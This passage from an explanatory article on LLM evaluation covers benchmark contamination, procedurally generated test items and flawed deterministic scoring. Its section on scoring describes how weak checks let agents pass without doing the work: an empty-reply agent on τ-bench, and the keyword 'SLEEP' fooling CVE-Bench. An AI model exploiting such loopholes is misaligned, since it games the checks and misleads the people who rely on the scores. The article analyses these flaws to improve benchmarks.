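This error lowers fidelity if an unexposed model solved the original item but fails the new version. But it can raise resistance, because an item that both copies of the model fail counts as a match. A model that had memorised the old answer might also be the only one to pass, as happened with the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified.

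Fidelity doesn't detect every broken item, because if the unexposed model failed the original, failing the broken version counts as agreement. Another item, in the appendix, asks how the Sun influences the oceans. The same combination of changes added "The Sun affects the ocean's salinity levels" as a wrong option, although the Sun does affect salinity by evaporating water.

When a strategy uses a model to write new questions, the model can also get the answers wrong. GPT-4o turned an MMLU item about everyday moral judgements into one about the definition of moral wrong, and a human expert disagreed with its answer. Sun and colleagues accept that a low-fidelity benchmark may still be good, but they treat low fidelity as a sign that people need to check the items. That checking removes much of the saving from changing items automatically.

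### Correcting the model instead of the items

Some researchers leave the items alone and try to suppress the model's memory of them during the test. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, do this partly because rewriting can change an item's meaning or difficulty. Their method slightly alters the numbers that represent the question inside the model, using a less contaminated model as a guide. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Chai, Yu and Sakuma also judge success by whether overall accuracy returns to the clean level, which can mislead, as the ten-item example shows.

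In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in practice. They trained Llama 2 7B on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and then tried several methods of suppressing its memory. They measured the effect on each question by sampling 50 answers and calculating the share that were correct.

One earlier method, LNE-blocking, reduced the gap between the contaminated and clean models' average scores from 32.4 percentage points to 2.1. But it left some questions too easy for the contaminated model and made others too hard. The first error added 10.4 points to the average and the second subtracted 8.4, so they almost cancelled. The average gap per question, ignoring its direction, was 18.8 points. Hou and colleagues were promoting their own method, which did best on their measure, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic behind the cancellation.

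Hou and colleagues also showed that comparing results item by item can reward a useless method. The clean Llama 2 model solved few of the questions, so a method that made the contaminated model fail every question would have left an average gap of 21.9 points per question between the two models, which is smaller than the gap for two of the three earlier methods. To prevent this, they group questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight, which ranks the useless method last.

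### Good results that mean little

Fidelity and resistance have the same weakness. On RepliQA, translating the questions into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.966 under mild contamination, compared with a resistance of 0.709 for the unchanged benchmark. This looks like the balance between fidelity and resistance that Sun and colleagues said no strategy achieved, but they left RepliQA out of their combined comparison because some strategies need multiple-choice options.

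However, calculating from the published tables gives the unexposed models a score of only about 1% to 5% on the RepliQA questions, probably because the prompts seem to have left out the invented documents. A change that made every question impossible would therefore have had a fidelity of about 0.965 and perfect resistance. The Chinese translation stopped the models from using answers they had memorised in English, but a test can't measure much when nearly every model fails every item.

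Resistance also falls for reasons unrelated to memorised answers. Mild contamination raised Falcon3 10B's GSM8K score by only 0.8 points, yet its result changed on 18.3% of the original items. About 9.5% must have gone from wrong to right and 8.8% from right to wrong. Much of this change was probably a side effect of further training. Sun and colleagues could have estimated that effect by training another copy on only the 20,000 non-benchmark examples. Chai and colleagues made a comparison copy of this kind.

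Some items are also close to the limit of what a model can do, so almost anything can change the result. When Hou and colleagues twice took one answer per question from the same clean model, the results differed on 19% of GSM8K questions. With 50 answers per question each time, the average difference in the share correct fell to 4.1 percentage points. Sun and colleagues' models seem to have been steadier, since translating GSM8K into Chinese and back changed only 1.5% of results. But putting a meaningless web link in front of the unchanged question changed 11.5%. They suggest that future work should allow for this uncertainty. Sampling several answers per question would do so, but it would take more compute.

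### How far the finding applies

Sun and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, all much smaller than today's leading ones. A larger model might recognise a reworded item more easily, which would lower resistance. It might also solve more of the items without having memorised them, so memorisation would add less to its score. We can't tell from this experiment which effect is stronger.

The contamination that Sun and colleagues called "mild" was also heavy. Three copies of a benchmark among 20,000 other examples make up between 11% and 17% of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the natural rate for reworded MuSR puzzles at 4 in 10,000. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the benchmark items also came at the very end of training. Items leaked accidentally in the middle of a web crawl could be memorised more weakly, so that swapping in a few synonyms would disrupt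 recall.

The "unexposed" models may already have seen some of the items in their original training, which would make the experiment underestimate what the leak added. Opoku and Banahene cite a survey which found that some methods for detecting such exposure can do no better than guessing.

Opoku and Banahene's own results support the main finding, though again with small models and deliberate fine-tuning. They leaked 100 GSM8K questions to each of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and held back another 100 for comparison. They repeated the training four times per model. Compared with the held-back questions, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by 25 percentage points in the original wording and by 19 points in rewordings the models had never seen. About 76% of the advantage therefore remained after rewording, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

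Small edits give little protection partly because models can learn something about an item that doesn't depend on its exact words. One of the four models, StableLM 2 1.6B, gained 18 points on the original wording and 21 on the rewordings, so comparing its scores on the two versions would not have revealed the contamination.

Rewording more of the item does help. In another experiment with the same model, Opoku and Banahene leaked ARC-Challenge questions along with the text of the correct option.

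| Version of the leaked item | Gain over unleaked items, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original | 49 |
| Question reworded, options unchanged | 51 |
| Question and options reworded | 24 |

The model got every leaked item right in its original form, so the first gain might have been larger on a harder test. Changing an item gave no protection if the options stayed the same, because the model could still pick out the text it had memorised. Even rewording everything removed only about half of the measured gain.

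The effect of a leak also depends on its format. In an earlier attempt, the leaked items listed the options and ended with the letter of the correct one. Accuracy on those items fell by 18 points because the scoring compared the options' texts and never showed the model any letters. A strategy's resistance to one kind of leak may therefore be weak evidence of its resistance to another.

The high resistance of newly written questions may also depend on the benchmark. Chai and colleagues trained a version of Mistral 7B on some items from a benchmark and tested it on others. On MMLU, its accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 40.6% for a clean copy. On TruthfulQA, it was 86.1%, compared with 26.9%. New TruthfulQA-style questions might therefore give much less protection than new MMLU questions did, since the model can learn what the answers tend to look like.

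### Whether a new test needs fidelity

Fidelity counts every change in difficulty as a loss. If new numbers make the arithmetic slightly harder, an unexposed model will fail a few more items and fidelity will fall, even if every new item is sound and tests the same skill. For items with partial marks, Sun and colleagues instead use the correlation between the old and new marks, which stays the same if every mark falls by the same amount. A uniformly harder test could therefore have perfect fidelity with partial marks but low fidelity with pass-or-fail marks.

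A changed benchmark must closely match the original if a designer wants to estimate memorisation from the gap between old and new scores, because score changes with other causes would be mistaken for memorisation. The match can be looser if the designer only wants to compare new scores with old published ones. In that case, the two versions need the same average difficulty for each model, but it doesn't matter much if some items become harder and others easier.

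Fidelity to the old benchmark matters little if a designer only wants a new test, because they can run every model on the new items and ignore the old scores. The new items must still be sound and measure the intended ability, but fidelity doesn't show that they do, since a faithful copy of a flawed benchmark keeps its flaws. A faithful rewrite of SWE-bench Verified, for example, would still reject some correct repairs.

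For this purpose, Sun and colleagues seem too harsh on strategies for writing new questions, since questions that are meant to be different can be expected to have low fidelity. The more serious objection is that a model wrote both the questions and the answers, so people would have to check them.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) says it is hard to keep the difficulty of a regularly updated benchmark, like LiveBench, steady. The paper uses "contamination resistance" differently, for a benchmark with too many possible items to memorise and a consistent level of complexity. Its example is the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. New items take almost no effort to make and don't have to match earlier ones one for one.

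## Generating items from known answers

In procedural generation, a program starts from a known answer and builds the item around it, so it never has to solve the item. To make a Caesar cipher item, for example, the program picks a message, shifts the letters and stores the original message as the correct answer.

### From a seed to an answer key

Suppose a designer wants to test whether a model can answer questions about a landlord's files. A generator could make the items in five steps:

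1. Take a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices that follow. The same seed always gives the same items, and a new seed gives new ones.
2. Sample the facts and store them in a table.
3. Write the facts into documents, using templates.
4. Write questions about the documents, also from templates.
5. Compute each answer from the table and store it.

One seed might produce these facts:

| Landlord | Tenant | Monthly rent | Start | End | Pet deposit |
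|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightwell Estates | Ana Ruiz | $1,400 | 1 February 2023 | 31 January 2025 | $300 |
| Brightwell Estates | Tom Adeyemi | $1,150 | 1 June 2024 | 31 May 2025 | None |
| Kestrel Lettings | Mei Tan | $1,600 | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 | None |

The generator turns each row into a lease. The model sees the leases and the questions but not the table.

| Question | Stored answer |
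|---|---|
| What is Tom Adeyemi's monthly rent? | $1,150 |
| How much rent was Brightwell Estates due in July 2024? | $2,550 |
| What pet deposit did Mei Tan pay? | Not applicable |
| What is Ivo Brandt's monthly rent? | Unknown |

The generated archive has no tenant called Ivo Brandt, so any figure the model gives for his rent is made up. With a real archive, someone would have to read every file to be sure that he wasn't in it.

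### RIKER

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) uses this method to build RIKER, a test of how well models answer questions about business documents (leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations). A program fills a database with people, companies, dates and amounts, then writes the documents from templates, without using a language model. The templates vary the tone, section order and standard wording.

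RIKER draws the names in its generated documents from shared lists and records how people are connected. Otherwise, the same employee might have a different manager in every report. An agent who closes a lease in one document can also write field reports and receive an evaluation in others. Questions can then draw on several documents, such as which of two landlords has more leases.

About half the questions are about a single document, 40% require combining information from several, and 10% are about people or details that don't exist. The model's answers are compared with the database using fixed rules.

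Roig tested 33 models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All 33 received a set of 110 documents totalling about 32,000 tokens. Only 24 could take in the 128,000-token set, and only 11 could take in the 200,000-token set of 637 documents. Each model answered every question eight times. The table shows how often six of the models answered correctly and how often they made up an answer when none existed.

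| Model | Correct, 32,000 tokens | Correct, 128,000 tokens | Correct, 200,000 tokens | Made up, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 94.7 | 84.4 | Not tested | 7.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 90.5 | 81.4 | 34.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.6 | 88.5 | 77.6 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.9 | 84.1 | Not tested | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.6 | 52.7 | Not tested | 35.4 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 38.2 | 22.6 | Not tested | 96.3 |

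Accuracy generally fell as the documents got longer, but much more for some models than for others. GLM-4.6 was among the best of the 11 models on the shortest set and the worst on the longest, although it officially supports that length.

Roig also found that combining information from several documents was harder than finding a fact in one. At 128,000 tokens, all 24 models did worse on multi-document questions. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 69.9% of the single-document questions right but only 26.6% of the multi-document ones. But at 32,000 tokens, nine of the 33 models did better on the multi-document questions, so the difficulty seems to depend partly on how much text there is to search.

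Models that were good at finding facts weren't always good at detecting when a fact was missing. In a separate test with 300 questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 found 95.1% of the facts that existed but made up answers to 17.3% of the questions that had none. GLM-4.5 found 96.7% and made up answers to only 2.1% of the questions without one.

GLM-4.5 had made up no answers on the shortest set, but that set contained only 11 questions of this kind. A designer who can generate questions can easily enlarge such a small sample. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, repeated the test with 35 models and many more questions. With its output set to be as predictable as possible, GLM-4.5 made up between 1.6% and 1.9% of answers at that length. No model got below 1.19%, and at 200,000 tokens every model tested was above 10%.

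Roig generated three more sets at 128,000 tokens from new seeds and gave them to four models to check that the scores didn't depend on one particular set of documents. The scores of the two best models varied by 1.5 percentage points across the four sets, and the weakest model's scores varied by 6.1. This suggests that a designer can replace a leaked set without changing the results much. But all four sets came from the same templates, so the test can't show whether different templates would have given different results.

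### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates 44 kinds of calculation and puzzle, from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku. Its program often makes the puzzle first and then solves it. This is nearly as good as starting from the answer, because a program can solve these puzzles reliably.

A puzzle can have more than one correct answer. In the N-Queens puzzle, the player places n chess queens on an n-by-n board so that none attacks another. A four-by-four board has two solutions, so a scorer that stored only one would mark the other wrong. BeyondBench therefore uses a solver to list every valid solution, accepts any of them, and drops puzzles that have none. For arithmetic, it computes the answer.

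Srivastava and colleagues also limit the size of each puzzle so that a model doesn't fail just because the solution is longer than the text it can produce. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, at about 12 tokens each. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens, before counting any reasoning.

They argue that contamination is negligible because each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible items. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² of them, the chance that a new item was among them would be less than 10¹² / 10¹⁵, or one in a thousand. But this assumes that the seed is new. They used seed 42 for all their main results so that others could reproduce them, and anyone can now use that seed to recreate the items and their answers. An evaluator who wants unseen items has to choose another seed.

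Giving models web search raised scores by only 0.3%, so looking up answers online doesn't seem to be a problem. Letting them run code helped far more. GPT-5 averaged 66.8% without tools and 83.6% with all of them, presumably because it could write programs to solve the puzzles. With a code tool, the benchmark is closer to a test of programming than of solving puzzles step by step.

Srivastava and colleagues also found that models scoring above 90% on benchmarks such as GSM8K got only about 50% on BeyondBench's generated tasks, and concluded that older benchmarks overestimate reasoning. The 50% figure appears to come from BeyondBench's hardest group of tasks. The gap need not be due to memorisation, because a model could be good at school word problems and bad at Sudoku without having memorised anything.

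### RepLiQA's invented documents

People can also write fictional documents. To build the RepLiQA dataset, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (*REPLIQA*, 2024) paid a data company to produce 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events. Each is about 1,000 words long and reads like a news story, company policy or similar text. One reports a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Sun and colleagues used RepLiQA in their experiments on changed benchmarks.

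Other workers read only a summary of each document and wrote five questions about it. As a result, about a fifth of the questions have no answer in the document. A third group then looked for the answers, so people still had to find the ground truth as they would for a real document. Together, the workers earned about 620 rupees (roughly $7) per document.

Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on RepLiQA and compared the results with TriviaQA, whose questions are about real subjects and come with Wikipedia articles. The models did better on TriviaQA, and one of them, Command R+, scored about twice as high there as on RepLiQA. This alone doesn't show that the models relied on memory, because RepLiQA's questions could be harder.

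In a second, more convincing comparison, Monteiro and colleagues gave six of the models the questions without the documents. On TriviaQA the models did about as well as they had with the documents, and the two GPT models did slightly better, so the models must have known many of the answers already. They did badly on RepLiQA, so a good score on that benchmark required reading the document.

The same check can reveal later contamination, because a newer model that can answer RepLiQA's questions without the documents has probably been trained on them. Monteiro and colleagues released the dataset in five parts, the last in June 2025, to delay when models could train on all of it.

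### Tasks that need more than one answer

Marking a long piece of work, such as a scientific analysis with many intermediate results, takes more than a single stored answer. PARAMETR-Bench, a small framework for testing agents on physics data, generates the marking criteria along with the data. Its designer writes a template for checking whether the agent calculated a galaxy's redshift, a measure of how much its light has stretched, within a certain range. The generator chose the galaxies and their redshifts, so it can fill in the names and numbers for each new dataset. A model judge then decides whether the agent's report meets each criterion.

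Generating items from known answers keeps the marking criteria in line with the data, but a bug in the generator can put the same mistake into every item and its criteria. The designer has to check the generator very carefully, since there may be no human review of each item to catch the mistake.

PARAMETR-Bench also tests whether generated items leak. The designer has published four seeds with their data and answers, to maximise the chance that developers train on them, and is keeping another four private. If later models do better on the published seeds than on the private ones, they have probably memorised the published data.

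The experiment is small, with four main tasks and initial results for four models from May 2026, and its contamination result is still pending. Each run has about 1,900 pass-or-fail criteria, but an early mistake can cause an agent to fail many of them, so the effective sample is smaller. The experiment also can't detect every kind of exposure. The generator's code is public, so a developer could train a model on thousands of other seeds, which would raise its score on both sets.

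*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) extends the idea to textbook subjects, where there is often no formula for generating answers. A language model reads a chapter and writes a series of steps that lead to an answer, then writes a question that those steps solve. A second model checks the steps, which is easier than solving the question from scratch. Experts reviewed a random tenth of the questions, spending about 24 minutes on each, and found wrong answers in 3% of those on machine learning and none in two sets on finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and checked the questions and were also among the models tested, so they may have had an advantage.

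### Training on the generator

Using a new seed largely protects a generated benchmark from contamination by leaked test items. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), which introduced a generated test of reading long texts, described generated benchmarks as "not prone to this type of contamination". However, a developer can train a model on other items from the same generator, and the model can learn how to solve the whole family.

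Training on generated tasks is now common. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for each correct answer, so developers need a large supply of tasks that a program can mark. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators for this purpose, in subjects such as algebra, logic and games. *TRON* (2026) lists three similar systems: SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE.

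Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 items from their own benchmark, BeyondBench, and then tested them on items generated from a different seed. Scores rose by 27% to 38% on the easy and medium tasks and by 10% to 15% on the hard ones. The researchers present the smaller gain on hard tasks as evidence that the benchmark resists contamination. However, the experiment also shows that training on a benchmark's items can raise scores substantially even when none of those items reappear in the test.

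Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general method for solving the puzzles as real learning. Whether it should count depends on what the score is meant to measure, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, and Srivastava and colleagues also use the score to draw conclusions about reasoning in general. Angulo and colleagues list generating fresh items from a published procedure as a remedy for models' reliance on familiar patterns. This seems to work only if developers haven't trained their models on that procedure.

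The evidence is mixed on whether such training improves reasoning more broadly. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated mathematics tasks and tested them on two sets of problems written by people. On GSM8K, each model gained only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one gained 1.1 points and the other 9.7.

Keeping a generator private doesn't fully prevent the problem, because training on one kind of generated task can raise a model's score on another. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model only on algorithmic tasks, its score on their algebra tasks rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format, which would still mislead anyone comparing that model with one that hadn't had the training.

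### Less variety than the numbers suggest

A generator can produce a huge number of nearly identical items. BeyondBench's N-Queens puzzles use boards from four to 12 squares wide. Without extra conditions, such as a queen already on the board, there are only nine different puzzles, and a model could memorise a solution to each. Its Tower of Hanoi items can use any three letters to label the pegs, which gives 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 versions of the same puzzle, but a model that has memorised one solution only has to swap the letters to solve the others.

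Templates have the same weakness. Roig warns that a RIKER-style generator with too little variation in its documents offers little or no protection against contamination. A model trained on a few hundred leases from the same templates could learn where the rent always appears and find it without understanding the rest of the lease.

*AlgoBench* (2026) sets a stricter standard for programming problems. A new problem should require a different algorithm or a solution of different efficiency, so that remembering how to solve the original isn't enough. Each of its 598 problems comes with a reference solution and a brute-force program that checks answers by trying every possibility. These problems vary more meaningfully than ones that only change names and numbers, but there are far fewer than 10¹⁵ of them.

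### Difficulty settings that don't work as intended

Generators usually have settings for difficulty, such as the number of disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle or the length of a list. Designers can raise these as models improve, which would help keep a benchmark from saturating. But a setting that makes a task harder for people, or harder in theory, may not make it harder for a model.

When Srivastava and colleagues tested models on cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, the accuracy of one GPT-OSS model rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues about each letter. This is an exception to their claim that difficulty always increases with the size of the puzzle. In other tasks, the difficulty rises too suddenly. Models that solved 80% to 90% of four-by-four Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of nine-by-nine ones, so neither size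 would be much use for comparing them.

PARAMETR-Bench had a similar problem. The two models tested at every difficulty level did worst on the hard setting, as intended, but better on medium than on easy. This could be chance, since there were only two seeds. The marking may also be responsible, because easy tasks have less data and so each mistake loses more marks. Islam and colleagues found that their easy and medium questions hardly distinguished between models, and kept only the hard ones. A designer should test the settings on several models before treating them as a scale of difficulty.

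### Whether artificial tasks predict real work

In the most common generated tests of reading long documents, the model must find one or more facts hidden in a large amount of unrelated text. These tests seem to be poor guides to other work with long documents. *MMLongBench* (2025) compared 46 models that can read both text and images, and found that none of these hidden-fact tests correlated strongly with its wider set of long-document tasks. *CoPE* (2026) compared several ways of adapting a model to longer texts. All of them scored nearly perfectly on two hidden-fact tests at lengths up to 64,000 tokens, but differed considerably on more realistic tasks.

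RIKER doesn't necessarily have the same fault. Its documents belong together, so a fact doesn't stand out from its surroundings, and many questions require several documents. But the documents are cleaner than most companies' files, with no scanning errors, inconsistent formats or contradictions between files.

Artificial tasks can also allow shortcuts that real work wouldn't. In one PARAMETR-Bench task, the agent was supposed to read the layout of a particle detector from an image. With one seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the image and worked out the layout from the data instead. This approach was valid, but it was possible only because the task used a simplified detector.

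Roig accepts that a good RIKER score doesn't guarantee good performance on real documents, but argues that a system that fails on RIKER will fail on real documents too. That claim may be too strong, because hundreds of reports from the same templates could be easier to confuse with one another than real documents are. A company could check by having its staff write and answer a few dozen questions about its own files, then testing whether the models rank in the same order as on RIKER.

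## Scoring with a fixed rule against the correct answer

A scorer has to recognise the correct answer in whatever form the model gives it. Deterministic scoring does this with a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same output. Confident writing doesn't affect the verdict, but the rule can still accept a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail).

### What each rule can verify

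| Rule | What it can verify | How a wrong answer passes | How a correct answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Short answers with one accepted form | The answer key is wrong | The model writes 0.5 and the key has 1/2 |
| Numeric tolerance | Measured or calculated quantities | The margin is too wide | The margin is narrower than reasonable rounding |
| Multiple choice | A choice between listed options | The model guesses | The model writes out the option instead of its letter |
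| Unit tests | What code does on the tested inputs | The fault affects an input nobody tested | The tests require a particular function name |
| State check | What an agent leaves behind, such as a changed database | The right state arises without the work | The key omits another valid end state |
| Machine-checked proof | That a proof establishes a formal statement | The statement doesn't match the problem | A mistake makes the statement unprovable |

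Exact matching can reject correct answers, even in mathematics. A program usually extracts the model's final answer, tidies the format and compares it with the key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs of this kind. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on one hard set. For example, a program may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours. The programs also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so a benchmark that uses them may understate progress.

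Two laboratories could also give the same answers very different scores because their checkers have different settings. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic scoring in reinforcement learning, where developers use many of the same rules to reward models. In one audit they cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

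A looser rule looks for the correct answer anywhere in the reply. This prevents many false fails, but it also accepts "not Paris" when the answer is Paris, or a reply that lists every capital in Europe.

The margin of error allowed in a numeric answer has to suit the question. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's review accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, as a margin of 0.01% would. That margin is fine for a distance in metres but not for a count.

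A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will be right a quarter of the time. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that rules can also mark a correct answer wrong when the model describes the right option instead of giving its letter. Stating the required format in the question helps prevent this.

Unit tests can check only the inputs they include. KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics chips, runs each program on random numbers but doesn't vary the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so code that would fail on other shapes can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this had inflated the measured rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

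Machine-checked proof is the strictest rule, but a proof assistant such as Lean verifies only the formal statement it receives. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks of formal proofs, 398 of them confirmed by machine. Some statements were vacuous. A theorem about even primes greater than 2, for instance, is true whatever its conclusion, because no such primes exist.

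### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers a benchmark's tasks, scoring and reporting. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed scoring in seven.

In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests and the scorer checks the final state of the booking database. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

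The rule gives a justified refusal the same score as doing nothing. A designer could also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why the change is impossible, or report the score on impossible tasks separately.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, had a similar fault. It used a model judge for some questions with no answer, and the judge accepted an empty reply.

In CVE-Bench, one kind of attack makes a database pause only if a guess about its contents is right, so the attacker can learn the contents from the delay. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. This inflated scores by 32.5%, according to Zhu and colleagues.

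State checks can also mark correct work as wrong. OSWorld's browser tasks used live websites, and by the time of the audit 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked because the sites had changed. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 points.

Before release, designers can catch many of these faults with little effort by running a few useless agents, such as one that does nothing and one that lists every possible answer. If any of them gets a substantial score, the rule needs fixing.

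### How scoring errors change the score

Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share p of the items. The scorer rejects a share a of its correct answers and accepts a share b of its wrong ones. The observed score is the correct answers that pass plus the wrong answers that pass:

observed score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose the scorer rejects 10% of correct answers (a = 0.10) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.20). A model with a true success rate of 70% then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%, and a model with a true rate of 30% scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. The stronger model's score is 1 point too low, while the weaker model's is 11 points too high because it gives more wrong answers that the scorer can accept.

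The formula can also be written as b + (1 − a − b)p. When two models have the same error rates, b cancels out of the difference between their scores:

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

Here the factor is 0.7, so a true gap of 40 points appears as 28. If a and b added up to 1, every model would get the same score. Smaller gaps are also harder to distinguish from chance, so with a factor of 0.7 a designer would need roughly twice as many items (1/0.7² ≈ 2) to detect the same true difference.

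If a designer knows the share of correct answers the scorer marks wrong (a) and the share of wrong answers it marks correct (b), they can calculate the true share of correct answers (p) from the observed score: p = (observed score − b) / (1 − a − b). People can estimate a and b by marking a random sample of outputs without seeing the scorer's results.

All this assumes that the scorer has the same error rates on every model, which is often untrue. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 60%. One writes in a style the scorer tends to accept, so a is 0.05 and b is 0.20, and it scores 65%. The other has these rates reversed and scores 50%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the scorer. Such differences do occur: Huang and colleagues found that rules reject more correct answers from stronger models.

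### Why the same model can get different scores

A deterministic scorer gives the same verdict on the same output, but a model may not produce the same output twice. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, but its output can still vary. The way the hardware divides up the work and groups requests causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which token ranks as most likely. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) studied this problem on multiple-choice tests.

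The effect can be larger for agents, because one different word early on may lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Even at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores with one harness ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

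Temperature 0 can also change the average score. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended setting and 20.4% at temperature 0. A designer who chooses temperature 0 for consistency may therefore measure the model's ability less accurately and still not get repeatable results.

A model's total score can stay stable between runs even when many of its results on individual tasks change. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development, two identical first attempts by the same model at temperature 0 received different verdicts on 11.5% of 980 tasks for one model and 12.7% for another. Scores can vary widely on long tasks with partial marks. One model in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

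This makes it easy to inflate a score, even unintentionally. *Lita* (2025) openly reports the best of four runs, on the grounds that results vary even at temperature 0. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the best of four will be about 1.5 points above the average, which is a large part of the two- or three-point improvements that papers often report.

Averaging several runs solves the problem but takes more compute. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and a one-point improvement about 36. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

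Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is relevant to a user who can recognise a good result among several attempts, and the 15.5% figure to a user who can't.

### Strengthening tests with plausible wrong patches

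OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and its successor mostly found tests that rejected correct repairs. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for the opposite fault. They used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the original repair and its tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on incidental details of the repair, such as the wording of an error message.
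2. A program traces which lines of code the repair affects, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that the tests don't yet run.
3. GPT-5 writes "mutants", variations on the repair that pass the original tests. Most are meant to contain a subtle fault. Models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the repair.
4. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

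In one Django issue, the task is to change how the program passes a password to a PostgreSQL database. The function that does this accepts only text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses passwords of other types, such as numbers, and those patches fail.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents, and 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the new tests. Agents' scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average, and the top agent's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

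The 19.8% figure is the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The original tests' false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong patches they accepted, was much higher. If the new tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the top agent's patches were wrong on 37.8% of the items, and the original tests accepted wrong patches on 16.6% of all items. The original tests therefore accepted about 44% of the agent's wrong patches.

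Under SWE-ABS, the top agent dropped to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank. But ranks change easily when scores are close, and the top five had started within 2.4 points. An earlier method, UTBoost, changed 24 of the 30 ranks while lowering scores by only 0.7 points on average. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order, is more informative. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS. So the weak tests had helped some agents noticeably more than others, though the rankings stayed broadly similar.

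Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. A reviewer could argue that support for numeric passwords was an unstated requirement in the Django issue, of the kind OpenAI objected to. Checking by hand, Yu and colleagues also found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 items still depended on details of the original repair, despite steps to prevent this, and they corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 items reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

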